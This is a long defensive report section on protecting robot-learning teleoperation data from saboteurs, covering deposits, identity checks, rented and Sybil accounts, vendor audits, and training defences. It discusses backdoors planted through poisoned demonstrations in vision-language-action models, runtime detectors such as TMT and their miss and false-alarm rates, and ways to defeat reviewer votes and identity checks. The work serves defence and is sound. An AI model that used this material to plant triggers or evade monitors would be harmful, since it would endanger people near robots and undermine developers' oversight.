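Blockchain networks use forfeitable deposits. Participants lock up tokens, known as a stake, and lose part of the stake if they break the rules, a penalty called slashing. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) argue that these penalties arose because rewards alone have a limited ability to get people to act in good faith, and that the penalties vary considerably between networks.

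The teleoperation platforms have so far relied mainly on rewards:

- **PrismaX.** Its paper has customers stake tokens to get access to data, but it describes no deposit for contributors. The people who check the data would earn tokens only if enough of a random sample of their decisions passed a further check. For remote operation of a robot arm, PrismaX's *Teleoperation Now and Future* (2025) describes a membership called Amplifier, and one promotion offered subscribers double points for every session. A membership fee makes extra accounts more expensive, but it isn't a deposit, because honest members don't get it back.
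- **BitRobot.** Contributors upload their work and get paid afterwards. Solana Compass' *BitRobot Launches Access ID System, Opening Its Robotics Lab Publicly on Solana* describes an identity that carries a record of each person's verified work. A banned contributor could lose that record, which belongs under *V* in the model rather than *D*.
- **Konnex.** A draft task in Konnex's *SN1 · RoboArm Simulator* lists a reward of 12.5 and a stake of 5, with an optional bond. Participants submit robot policies or scripts rather than human demonstrations, and a computer replays them in simulation. The network is still running on test tokens, according to Konnex's *Roadmap*.

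Symbiotic, which sells staking technology, promises to penalise robot operators who misbehave, under conditions set by whoever owns the network. It calls verification on the blockchain critical for this. A program can verify that somebody uploaded an episode and can count spills in a simulation, but it can't establish that an operator deliberately passed a knife too close to someone's hand. A person would have to judge that before the operator's deposit was taken.

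Some of those judgements would be wrong. Suppose two of 1,000 operators are saboteurs, the checks catch each of them with the same 18 percent probability, and the developer wrongly punishes 1 percent of the honest operators. On average, about 27 honest operators would lose their deposits for every saboteur who did. Operators with unusual habits, such as the left-handed operator in the earlier example, would be at greater risk of being wrongly punished.

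The loss would also hurt some people far more than others. $200 is about 13 hours' pay for a Micro1 contributor earning $15 an hour, but ten or eleven full shifts' pay for the part-timers in Shanxi. Li Chenchen, the laid-off IT worker with no savings left, could hardly have paid it. A competitor or a state could give its saboteur the money. A deposit large enough to deter sabotage might therefore exclude more honest workers than saboteurs.

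Holding back part of each month's pay wouldn't require workers to have savings, but it would amount to an interest-free loan from people who may need the money for rent. It would also give a dishonest vendor an excuse to keep workers' wages. For individual operators, the small gain in deterrence doesn't seem to justify these harms.

Deposits make more sense for vendors, which can do more damage and can better afford to wait for their money. A developer could withhold 10 percent of the contract price for a year, or $100,000 on a $1 million contract. The period would have to be long because a backdoor can stay hidden for some time. The contract should also forbid the vendor from recovering the money from its workers' wages.

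A large penalty gives the vendor a reason to hide sabotage by one of its own operators. The developer could reduce that temptation by promising to release the money if the vendor reports the sabotage first and helps trace the affected episodes.

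## Can developers know and supervise the person at the controls?

A ban or a lost deposit can deter an operator only if the developer knows who was operating the robot. Employers have a similar problem with their own staff. In *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) count as an insider anyone who has or once had permission to use an organisation's critical assets. A remote operator fits that description because the robot learns from whatever they record. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief of the software company SailPoint, also counts contractors, vendors and partners as insiders.

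The standard precaution is to give insiders no more access than their job requires. A remote operator needs to move one robot and see through its cameras, but doesn't need to choose the scene, write the instruction, open stored files or know which model the data will train. Without that access, a saboteur can change only the robot's movements.

### Identity checks and rented accounts

Applicants for robot work don't always have to prove much about themselves at first. OpenTrain AI's job advertisement *Robot Teleoperator* (2026) offered $30 to $55 an hour for shifts in a US robotics facility. Applicants had to send a résumé, a LinkedIn profile, a phone number and their location, answer four screening questions and take a short interview with an AI. The advertisement didn't mention an identity or background check, though the employer may carry one out later.

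Platforms for text-based AI work often require more proof of identity. Scale AI's Outlier collects government identity documents, selfies and possibly biometric data, according to DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a Scam*. But a worker can pass these checks and then hand the account to someone else.

For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in verified accounts. Outlier bases pay on local wages, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn much more through a European or American account. Some workers buy such an account, while others work for its owner and split the wages.

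The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in the resident's name, using a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home. Outlier sent a text message to the Spanish phone and then asked for photo identification, and the reporters stopped there. The man claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work each day.

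The reporters then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then $30 more, then another $50, and the reporters paid $100 but received nothing. They then posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40 percent of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him 50 percent. Another showed them the address of the Italian proxy he worked through.

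The reporters never obtained a working account, so their investigation doesn't establish how often the trade succeeds. The claim about ten accounts a day may be exaggerated. The workers' screenshots are better evidence that some hidden workers do gain access. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to accounts, some of them fake. Both investigations covered AI training in general rather than robot data.

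Platforms catch some of these accounts. One Kenyan coordinator complained to AlgorithmWatch's reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. Outlier says it checks identity and looks for suspicious behaviour.

Robot data workers have a similar reason to rent accounts. Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that some buyers will pay extra for recordings from American homes, and that wages in the US can be three times those in India or Vietnam. But chore videos also show the home, and a vendor told Yang that Indian kitchens look very different from American ones, so a reviewer might notice that a supposedly American contributor has an Indian kitchen. A teleoperator's recordings show the robot's surroundings and not the operator's, so remote teleoperation is probably more exposed to account rental.

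Most people in the account trade want higher pay, but a saboteur could also buy an account. One seller advertised a $70 account that paid $35 an hour. Two hours of work would cover the price, so a saboteur would lose very little money if the account were banned.

### Checking again during the work

A developer can repeat the checks while the operator works. The table shows what each check would confirm, though its last column is partly inferred from the trade in accounts.

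| Check | What it confirms | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document at sign-up | A real person helped open the account | That person hands the account over |
| Internet address | The traffic seems to come from the right place | The operator uses a residential proxy |
| Equipment sent to a verified address | Somebody there received it | Someone elsewhere controls it |
| Selfies at random times | The account's owner can reach the camera | The owner cooperates, or the image is fake |
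| Style of movement | The same person is operating as before | The wrong person has operated from the start |
| Supervisor who knows the operators | The right person is in the seat | The supervisor is in on it |

The third row has a precedent in office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes fraudulent remote IT workers who planned to recruit people in the United States to receive company laptops, which others would then control remotely. They also researched software for handling live video, so a video call may not confirm who is working either.

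An operator's way of moving is harder to hand over than an account. The system that Yan and colleagues built to recognise operators by their steering is too unreliable for a decision based on one second of movement, but a developer could combine many seconds before raising an alarm. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 500 operators each work 20 shifts a month and the system wrongly flags 1 percent of those 10,000 shifts, raising 100 false alarms. If ten accounts also changed hands that month and the system caught eight, staff could resolve all 108 alarms with five-minute calls in nine hours. The system would need to allow for operators who improve with practice, and to start from a trustworthy recording of each operator, ideally made in front of a supervisor.

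### One person with many accounts

Handing over an account hides who did the work. Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts controlled by one attacker, also distort the comparisons between workers that developers might use to find bad work. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes attackers whose accounts all give the same random answer, which can lead the platform to reject careful workers who answered independently.

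Suppose a project has 40 honest reviewers with one account each, and three randomly chosen accounts review each episode. Honest reviewers recognise a harmful episode half the time. One saboteur opens extra reviewer accounts and always uses them to approve harmful episodes.

| Accounts the saboteur controls | Saboteur holds at least two of the three votes | Nobody objects to a harmful episode |
|---|---|---|
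| 0 | 0% | 13% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% |
| 25 | 33% | 33% |

With 25 accounts, the saboteur can decide a third of all majority votes alone. Rechecking every episode that draws an objection helps when there are ten false accounts, but even then about a fifth of harmful episodes go undetected.

The other comparisons also fail when one person controls several accounts. The Dawid-Skene model treats accounts that always agree as several accurate people, and peer prediction pays them for agreeing. If the developer has someone else record a rare scene again, that person may be the saboteur under another name, repeating the same harmful detour. Limits on newcomers fail too, because a saboteur can buy established accounts. At $70 each, the ten accounts needed in the earlier example would cost $700, assuming the sellers delivered.

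Better statistics can't show that one person is running several accounts, because all these methods assume the number of people is known. Teleoperation allows a simple test. A person can hardly steer two robots at once, so a developer who suspects that ten accounts belong to one person can require all ten to work at the same time. The saboteur would then have to find nine helpers, any of whom might reveal the scheme. The test wouldn't work for reviewers, who can use several accounts at once by switching between browser windows.

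### Supervised sites, logs and separate duties

Counting people is much easier at a supervised site. China has announced at least 60 robot training centres, and Tesla trains its Optimus humanoid in its own facilities in California, according to Yang. At a supervised site, the developer can see who sits at each robot and control which objects come in. An operator who wants to use an unusual green mug as a trigger would have to smuggle one past staff or find one already in the room.

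Supervisors are less useful for spotting harmful movements. A supervisor who watches 20 operators one at a time has about a 5 percent chance of seeing any particular episode. If an operator records three harmful episodes, the supervisor has a 14 percent chance of seeing at least one, and must still recognise it as harmful.

After a shift, developers can use a log that links every episode to an operator, a robot, a scene, a time and a reviewer. If they find a problem in one episode, the log should let them quickly find the rest of that operator's work. SecureWorld quotes a complaint that most organisations reconstruct what an insider did only after the personnel or legal department raises a concern, which would be too late if developers had already trained the robot on the data.

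The log should also record deletions. Where operators delete their own spoiled attempts, as at Encord, a saboteur could delete their good episodes with the green mug and keep only the harmful ones. The developer should keep deleted recordings for a while, and its own server should write the log so that operators and vendors can't edit it.

Gardner and colleagues also recommend separation of duties, so that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. For robot data, different people would record, label and approve each episode. An attack that combines an object with a phrase in the instruction would then usually need both an operator and a labeller.

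The developer should assign a reviewer to each episode at random. Suppose an operator submits three harmful episodes and has one accomplice among 20 reviewers, and the honest reviewers recognise half of the harmful episodes. If the operator can choose the reviewer, all three episodes will pass. With random assignment, the chance that all three pass is 14.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent if there were no accomplice. Separating the jobs of operator and reviewer would therefore do little to stop this pair unless the developer also controlled who reviews whose work.

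The last control is a waiting period before any new data enters training. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, recommends something similar for text collected from sites such as Wikipedia, which should pause editing long enough to review recent changes before releasing a copy. If a robot developer holds episodes for a month and learns in the third week that somebody rented out an account, it can remove that account's recordings before training on them. Waiting doesn't help if the developer learns nothing new in that time, and the NSA warns that subtle changes can look valid to human reviewers.

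Most of these are recommended practices without experimental support for robot data. Gardner and colleagues base their advice on more than 3,000 insider incidents in which the perpetrator was convicted or found liable, which leaves out insiders whom nobody caught. Cases alone also can't establish how many attacks a particular control prevents.

### Checking the vendor

When a developer buys data, the vendor often checks the operators' identities, keeps the logs, employs the reviewers and reports the quality figures. It can also alter every file. A dishonest vendor could falsify all of this together, so the buyer needs some evidence that the vendor doesn't control.

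The raw recording, as it left the robot or camera, is one source of such evidence. NSA recommends protecting data with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. A signature identifies who vouched for the file. If the buyer's own equipment calculates and signs the hash during recording, the vendor can't later edit images or actions unnoticed. This check would expose the altered video colours in Rathbun and colleagues' attack. If the vendor signs the hash instead, it can edit the file before signing.

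The vendor Lao Tai developed direct-upload headbands to prevent resale. A buyer could also adapt these so that recordings reach the buyer before the vendor can edit them. Neither direct uploads nor signatures prevent an operator from recording a harmful movement.

The buyer also needs to know which episodes came from the same person, but not the person's name. The vendor can give each operator a random code and keep the list of names. But the vendor might invent people or split one person's work among several codes, so the buyer should check the codes against other information, such as hours recorded. According to Yang, Micro1 has about 4,000 people who send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. That is about 40 hours each, which fits the company's minimum of 10 hours a week. A code with 200 hours in one week could not belong to one person, because a week has only 168 hours. A careful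 vendor would avoid impossible totals, so the buyer should also pick some codes at random and ask to meet the people behind them.

Those codes are of little use if an order passed through so many middlemen that the vendor doesn't know who did the work. A contract can require the vendor to name every subcontractor and hold each to the same rules. Big technology companies usually don't disclose which data firms they use, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*, but a vendor can give its customer a confidential list of subcontractors without publishing it.

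A buyer can test the vendor's quality figures with a fairly small random sample, as long as the buyer chooses the episodes. Suppose the vendor reports that 2 percent of episodes are faulty, and the buyer finds eight faulty episodes in a sample of 100. If the vendor's figure were right, the chance of finding eight or more would be about one in a thousand. The vendor may have lower standards for what counts as acceptable, but the buyer has good reason to inspect the rest.

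The buyer can also have its own staff or another vendor record some of the same tasks. This should expose a vendor that has taught all its operators the same bad habit, because the outsiders' movements will differ across all the tasks. It is a poor way to find a backdoor planted in only a few episodes. If the buyer re-recorded a random 1 percent of the scenes in a 20,000-episode dataset, the sample would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one harmful episode if there were 200 of them, but only a 10 percent chance if there were ten. A reviewer would still have to notice that the harmful episode differed from the new recording.

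Audit rights would let the buyer check what the recordings don't contain. An auditor could visit without warning, compare operator codes with the payroll, and speak to operators in private. These rights have to cover subcontractors, or a vendor could pass the work to a firm the buyer has no right to inspect.

### Official guidance

NSA wrote its guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers only part of what a buyer of robot data would want. It recommends keeping a permanent record of changes, in which users can add entries but not rewrite old ones, and having whoever changes the data sign the new version. If the record fails a certificate check before training, the guidance recommends that the developer stop and audit the whole database.

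The guidance also urges buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free of known compromised data. This gives limited protection, because a vendor could sign without knowing about a saboteur, or could lie. The certificate might still help a buyer hold the vendor responsible afterwards.

One of the guidance's rules of thumb could mislead a robot developer. It associates gradual changes in performance with ordinary changes in the system's surroundings, and sudden changes in performance with an attack. But a robot with a backdoor may show no change until somebody presents the trigger, and even then a single dropped knife could look like an accident.

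NSA's advice focuses on files and offers little help with supervising the people who make them. Insider-threat guidance fills some of that gap. Besides separation of duties, Gardner and colleagues recommend monitoring remote access, establishing what behaviour is normal, and including trusted outside organisations in risk assessments. CISA revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, adding material on how remote work changes an organisation's control over physical and digital access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Both guides are written for all kinds of organisations, so a robot developer would have to turn the advice into specific contract terms.

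### Costs to workers and to the data

Much of this supervision would fall on people who already have little privacy. People who record chores film the inside of their homes. In India, thousands of factory workers wear cameras that record every movement, and many fear surveillance, job losses and a lack of legal protection, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). Repeated face checks and movement profiles would add personal data that workers can't change if it leaks.

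Mercor, a vendor whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a security breach in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the company linked the breach to an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used software library, which affected thousands of companies. According to a complaint described in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, the stolen files included about three terabytes of video and identity-verification data, such as interview recordings and government documents. Hausfeld is a law firm pursuing the claim, so it has an interest in making the breach look serious. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April, and that plaintiffs also accused it of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing that data with clients.

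Developers and vendors should keep as little face and document data as possible, because criminals could steal it and use it to open more false accounts. Outlier keeps identity data for up to two years, according to DeleteMe. A separate registration service, like the one in the AVeCQ system described earlier, could instead check each person once and give the developer only a code.

Closer monitoring might also make workers more resentful. Gardner and colleagues report that insiders who feel more supported by their organisation tend to misbehave less often. This correlation doesn't prove that better treatment prevents sabotage, but it is a reason to prefer checks that workers find fair.

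To reduce cheating, Scale AI has barred users in certain countries from projects, according to Business Insider. The news agency AFP reported that data labellers in Kenya say Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 and left them unpaid. Scale AI said that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed work.

Excluding workers from a country can make them harder to identify. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Remotasks' departure from Kenya may explain why so many of the people who offered to work on rented accounts were Kenyan. They had experience but no legitimate way to use it. A country ban shuts out honest workers and may not stop a saboteur who can pay for an account from elsewhere. Paying similar rates across countries would probably do more to reduce the account trade, but developers would lose much of the saving that led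 them to hire abroad.

Moving all the work to supervised sites would also make the data less varied, because a furnished test flat can't reproduce all the differences between homes. Micro1's contributors live in 71 countries, and the vendor who described Indian kitchens to Yang said that even the brooms differ from American ones.

Supervised sites also have a security drawback. If a developer replaced 4,000 people filming at home with 100 operators at one site, each person's average share of the data would rise from 0.025 percent to 1 percent, the poisoning rate in Huang and colleagues' main experiments. A saboteur would be easier to identify but could do more damage before being identified. It may be better to use supervised sites for work with knives, hot liquids and other obvious dangers, and to keep collecting recordings of ordinary chores from many homes.

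## Can training limit the damage one contributor does?

If some harmful episodes get past the reviewers and supervisors, a developer with a log of who recorded each episode can still limit each person's share of the training data, keep different people's data separate during training, or remove one person's episodes later. Without such a log, the developer has to rely on methods that apply to the whole dataset.

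### Capping each contributor's share

A developer can cap each contributor's share of the training data by leaving out the surplus episodes, or by keeping them and giving each one less weight. A cap works best against bad habits, which usually have to appear in a large share of the data before the robot learns them.

A cap on each person's share of the data does much less against a backdoor, since three harmful episodes were enough to disable SmolVLA. The public collection that Bühler and Schutera describe contains 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets, an average of about 48 per dataset. A 1 percent cap would allow 229 episodes per person, so it would affect few uploaders. Keeping everyone below three episodes would require at least 11,450 contributors, and a saboteur could get around even that limit with two accounts.

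### Robust imitation learning

Some training methods don't need to know who contributed which data, because they reduce the influence of any data that doesn't fit the rest. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, used a statistical technique called the median of means. For example, the mean of 9, 10, 11, 10, 9, 11, 10, 10 and 100 is 20, twice what it would be without the 100. If the numbers are split in order into three batches of three, the batch means are 10, 10 and 40, and the median of those means is 10.

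The method, Robust Behavior Cloning, applies this to the training error. At each step it splits the recorded state-action pairs into random batches and measures how much better or worse one candidate policy fits each batch than a rival policy does. It then updates both policies using only the batch with the median difference. If *ε* is the share of corrupted pairs, a batch may contain at most 1/(3*ε*) pairs, which is 33 pairs at 1 percent corruption. At that rate, a dataset of 60,000 pairs has 600 corrupted pairs and about 1,800 batches, so at least two thirds of the batches are clean even if every corrupted pair lands in a different batch.

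The theory allows an attacker to change just under half of the pairs in any way, but its limit on batch size permits a batch of even one pair only when *ε* is at most a third. Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, using demonstrations from trained programs. They replaced up to 20 percent of the actions with extreme or random values. The robust version performed nearly as well on this data as a policy trained on clean data, while ordinary imitation learning did far worse.

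These are strong results against scattered bad actions, but the guarantee covers only the average error over situations that the honest expert visits. If no honest contributor recorded the green mug from the earlier backdoor example, scenes with the mug don't count towards that average, and a policy could satisfy the guarantee with the backdoor intact. The method might still weaken the backdoor because it tends to skip unusual batches, but it would then probably also learn less from honest recordings of rare situations.

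### Separate policies for separate contributors

A developer can also keep a contributor's data from affecting most of the trained system. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a set of images into parts, trained a classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigned each image to a part based only on that image. Adding or removing one image therefore changes at most one vote. If an answer wins by nine votes to two, an attacker can add or remove three images without changing the result.

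*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended this to policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. Each recorded run was assigned whole to one part of the data, so *K* poisoned runs can corrupt at most *K* policies. Some moments are still vulnerable because the vote is close, and a wrong choice at those moments can have serious consequences, for example when the ball is about to reach the paddle in the video game Pong. Adding up the votes over several recent moments strengthened the guarantees.

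For robot data, it makes sense to divide contributors rather than episodes into groups and train one policy per group. If there are 11 groups, a saboteur can record hundreds of episodes and still corrupt only one policy. Everyone from the same vendor should go into the same group, or a dishonest vendor could corrupt all 11. The developer should also assign groups at random and keep the assignments secret. A saboteur needs to corrupt six policies for a majority, and six randomly assigned accounts would land in six different groups only about 19 percent of the time.

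Robot actions are usually continuous values, such as a speed or a joint angle, so a simple majority vote among the policies won't work. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) takes the median of the models' outputs instead. With 11 policies, the median of a single action value is the sixth in order of size. If five policies come from corrupted groups, the values from the six honest policies can't all be above the median or all below it, so the median stays within their range.

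The same reasoning applies to a safety limit. If *T* is the number of policies (an odd number) and *m* is how many of them stay within the limit, the median stays within it as long as an attacker corrupts no more than

*R* = *m* − ⌈*T*/2⌉

policies, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose an arm should move no faster than 10 cm per second near a person. If all 11 policies respect that, *R* is 5. If only eight do, *R* is 2.

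According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), partitioning also protects against backdoors, provided they depend on poisoned training data. If one group contains all the green-mug episodes, only that group's policy learns the harmful response, and the other ten can outvote it. But all 11 policies would normally start from the same pretrained model, and poison in that model could affect all of them.

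### When the median hits the obstacle

Staying within the range of the honest policies isn't always safe. Suppose a post stands in the robot's way and one of eleven groups is corrupt. Five honest policies steer 10 cm to the left of the post and five steer 10 cm to the right. If the saboteur sets the corrupted policy's value to zero, that value is the median and the arm goes straight into the post. One corrupted group is enough to cause this, although the guarantee nominally tolerates five.

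The median can also fail when every policy is honest, because the developer has to take it separately for each part of the movement. In this invented example, some policies lift the arm over the post:

| Route | Policies | Sideways | Upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the post | 4 | −10 cm | 0 cm |
| Right of the post | 4 | +10 cm | 0 cm |
| Over the post | 3 | 0 cm | +20 cm |
| Median of all 11 | – | 0 cm | 0 cm |

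The combined action goes straight ahead at the height of the post, which none of the policies chose.

People prefer different routes. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates a delivery task in which one scripted user wants the robot to go through the lower of two gaps in a wall and two others want the upper one. A robot that aimed halfway between the gaps would hit the wall. One remedy would be to have the policies vote on a route, then take the median only among those that chose the winning one. A corrupted policy could break a tie between two routes, but both would be safe. None of these studies tested this approach on a robot arm.

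### What partitioning costs

Each policy learns from only a fraction of the data. If 2,200 episodes are split into 11 equal groups, each policy gets 200, and giving each one 2,200 would require 24,200 in total. If only one contributor recorded a certain kind of drawer, ten of the 11 policies will have no examples of opening it in their training data, and they will outvote the one that does.

Performance could fall quickly in Levine and Feizi's image tests. The last column gives the number of images that could be added or removed while the method still guaranteed a correct answer for half of the test images.

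| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

For photographs and traffic signs, using more parts made the classifiers so inaccurate that the guarantee weakened too. Robot manipulation is presumably closer to these tasks than to recognizing handwritten digits. A developer who trusts the images and suspects only the labels can let every classifier learn general visual features from all the images, which raises accuracy on the photographs with 50 parts to 90.9 percent. A robot developer worried only about a dishonest labeller might be able to do something similar.

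Training 11 policies, each on an eleventh of the data, doesn't have to take 11 times as long as training one policy on everything. Running them is the bigger problem, because the robot needs an output from all 11 before it can act. π0.5 has about three billion parameters, so 11 full copies would have about 33 billion. Sharing most of the model between the policies would save memory, but the shared part would have to be trained on data the developer trusts.

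Better ways of partitioning the data may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each item to train several models. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on defences against poisoning. If the conjecture is right, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models need as little data as possible to learn the task. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need fewer demonstrations.

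Another approach keeps a single policy and adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one episode. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on a simulated running robot, among other tasks. The average score fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as the noise increased. For the same guaranteed performance, the method tolerated about a tenth as many poisoned episodes as poisoned individual time steps. The episode limit is the relevant one here because contributors supply whole episodes.

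### Catching a backdoor while the robot runs

A developer who has already trained a policy can watch for signs that a trigger has set off a backdoor. The detector described in *TMT*, from October 2026, monitors the internal activity of a VLA model. It learns from runs that the developer trusts to be free of triggers, and the developer doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. The detector can raise an alarm if the model's internal representation of its input looks abnormal, or if that representation changes abnormally from one layer to the next.

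The researchers trained the detector on three simulated household tasks and tested it on seven others. The attacks were BadVLA, GoBA, and DropVLA, which makes the gripper open when a red dot and the word "carefully" appear together. In a separate comparison, the detector's training data included normal runs of all the tasks.

| Attack | Caught, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught, new tasks, input test alone | Caught, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks |
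|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 100% | 1.3% |

On new tasks, the detector missed about a sixth of the GoBA runs and more than a quarter of the DropVLA runs. GoBA matters most here because an on-site operator could carry it out. Detectors designed to spot failures did poorly on GoBA, possibly because a robot that picks up the wrong object still moves smoothly and purposefully.

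The results on new tasks also depend on the detector having already found a suspicious run on a familiar task, which it uses to choose the layers that the layer test monitors. Until then it has only the input test, which caught almost no GoBA runs on new tasks. The backdoor may therefore have to be triggered at least once before the detector matches its headline figures.

False alarms would be a problem wherever triggers are rare. If one run in 10,000 contained a GoBA trigger, then over 10,000 runs of new tasks the detector would raise an average of about 857 false alarms and 0.83 real ones. On familiar tasks, it would raise about 60 false alarms. An alarm can also come too late. With DropVLA on new tasks, the alarm came an average of five to six policy decisions after the trigger appeared, and by then the robot might have dropped what it was holding.

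On a real arm controlled by π0.5, the detector caught every GoBA run on two new tasks without a false alarm. But each task had only 30 runs, and a much simpler anomaly detector did equally well.

### Removing a known backdoor

*TMT* also tests a way to remove the backdoors. A frozen copy of the poisoned policy acts as a teacher and sees only scenes without the trigger. A second copy learns to take the same actions as the teacher whether or not the trigger is there. Success in triggered runs rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 percent, and normal performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the repair requires matching scenes with and without the trigger, so the developer must already know what the trigger is.

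Training for longer on clean data is less reliable. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested this on models that answer in text. For one model and task, five of six backdoors still worked more than 83 percent of the time afterwards. A targeted edit of the model's weights, using 64 clean examples, disabled all six. The paper doesn't test robot policies, where the harmful behaviour may be harder to locate. *VLA-Forget* (2026) argues that this behaviour can come from the vision system, the part that connects vision to language, or the part that produces actions, and proposes editing all three.

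### Removing one contributor's data

If the log identifies the harmful contributor, the safest remedy is to delete their episodes and retrain the policy from a point before it learned from any of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, compared this with methods that need less computation, using a real robot arm. Of their 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 taught the robot to release it in the wrong place, which knocked over the target object. They tested π0.5 and ACT, a policy trained from scratch, in 20 trials per version.

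| Version | π0.5, successes | ACT, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 2 | 5 |
| Retrained without the harmful 30 | 19 | 20 |
| Extra training on the clean 100 | 18 | 9 |
| Edited towards clean actions where the harmful ones began | 17 | 18 |
| Trained to fit the harmful 30 badly | 8 | 7 |

Retraining worked for both policies. Extra training on clean data worked almost as well for π0.5 but left ACT failing more than half the time. A statistical test could still identify the 30 demonstrations as training data after the clean training and the targeted edit, so a policy that performed well could still retain traces of them.

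Twenty good trials don't prove that the harm is gone, either. Even the version of π0.5 trained on all 130 demonstrations worked properly from two of the cup's starting positions. Harmful demonstrations also made up 23 percent of the 130, far more than a backdoor needs, and none of the harm depended on a hidden trigger.

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers should keep a copy of the model from before each new contributor's or vendor's data entered training. With partitioned training, they would need to retrain only one of the 11 policies.

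Removing a contributor's influence is harder when a robot keeps learning on the job, because later corrections depend on what it learned from earlier ones. This happens when operators in Manila take over shop robots in Tokyo. Pathak and Krishna simulated three scripted users taking turns correcting a robot, and compared the result of each removal method with a robot that the removed user had never corrected. When users took full control, repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order reproduced that robot, to within ordinary training variation, but mixing the same corrections together and training once did not. The log therefore has to record the order of the updates and the random settings, as well as who supplied the data.

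No method fully worked at intermediate strengths when users only nudged the robot. The recorded action was then

*a* = (1 − *α*) · *a*(robot) + *α* · *a*(user)

where *α* is the strength of the correction. At *α* = 0.3, 70 percent of the recorded action came from the robot, including anything the removed user had taught it. Deleting that user's own corrections left their influence in everyone else's.

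Ignoring the harmful user and continuing with the others wasn't enough either. When the remaining users all opposed one of the harmful user's habits, the habit faded to 15 percent of its original strength and stayed there, because the system kept reusing the harmful user's old corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced the habit to about 2 percent.

All this depends on the developer knowing whose data to remove. Pathak and Krishna's log identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85 to 95 percent of runs. With six users who merely had different preferences, however, its ranking of their influence was no better than ranking them by number of corrections. Tools such as CUPID and DataMIL, which Li and colleagues discuss in their cup study, can help trace a policy's performance to individual episodes, but a developer who has never seen the backdoor triggered has no bad behaviour to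 trace.
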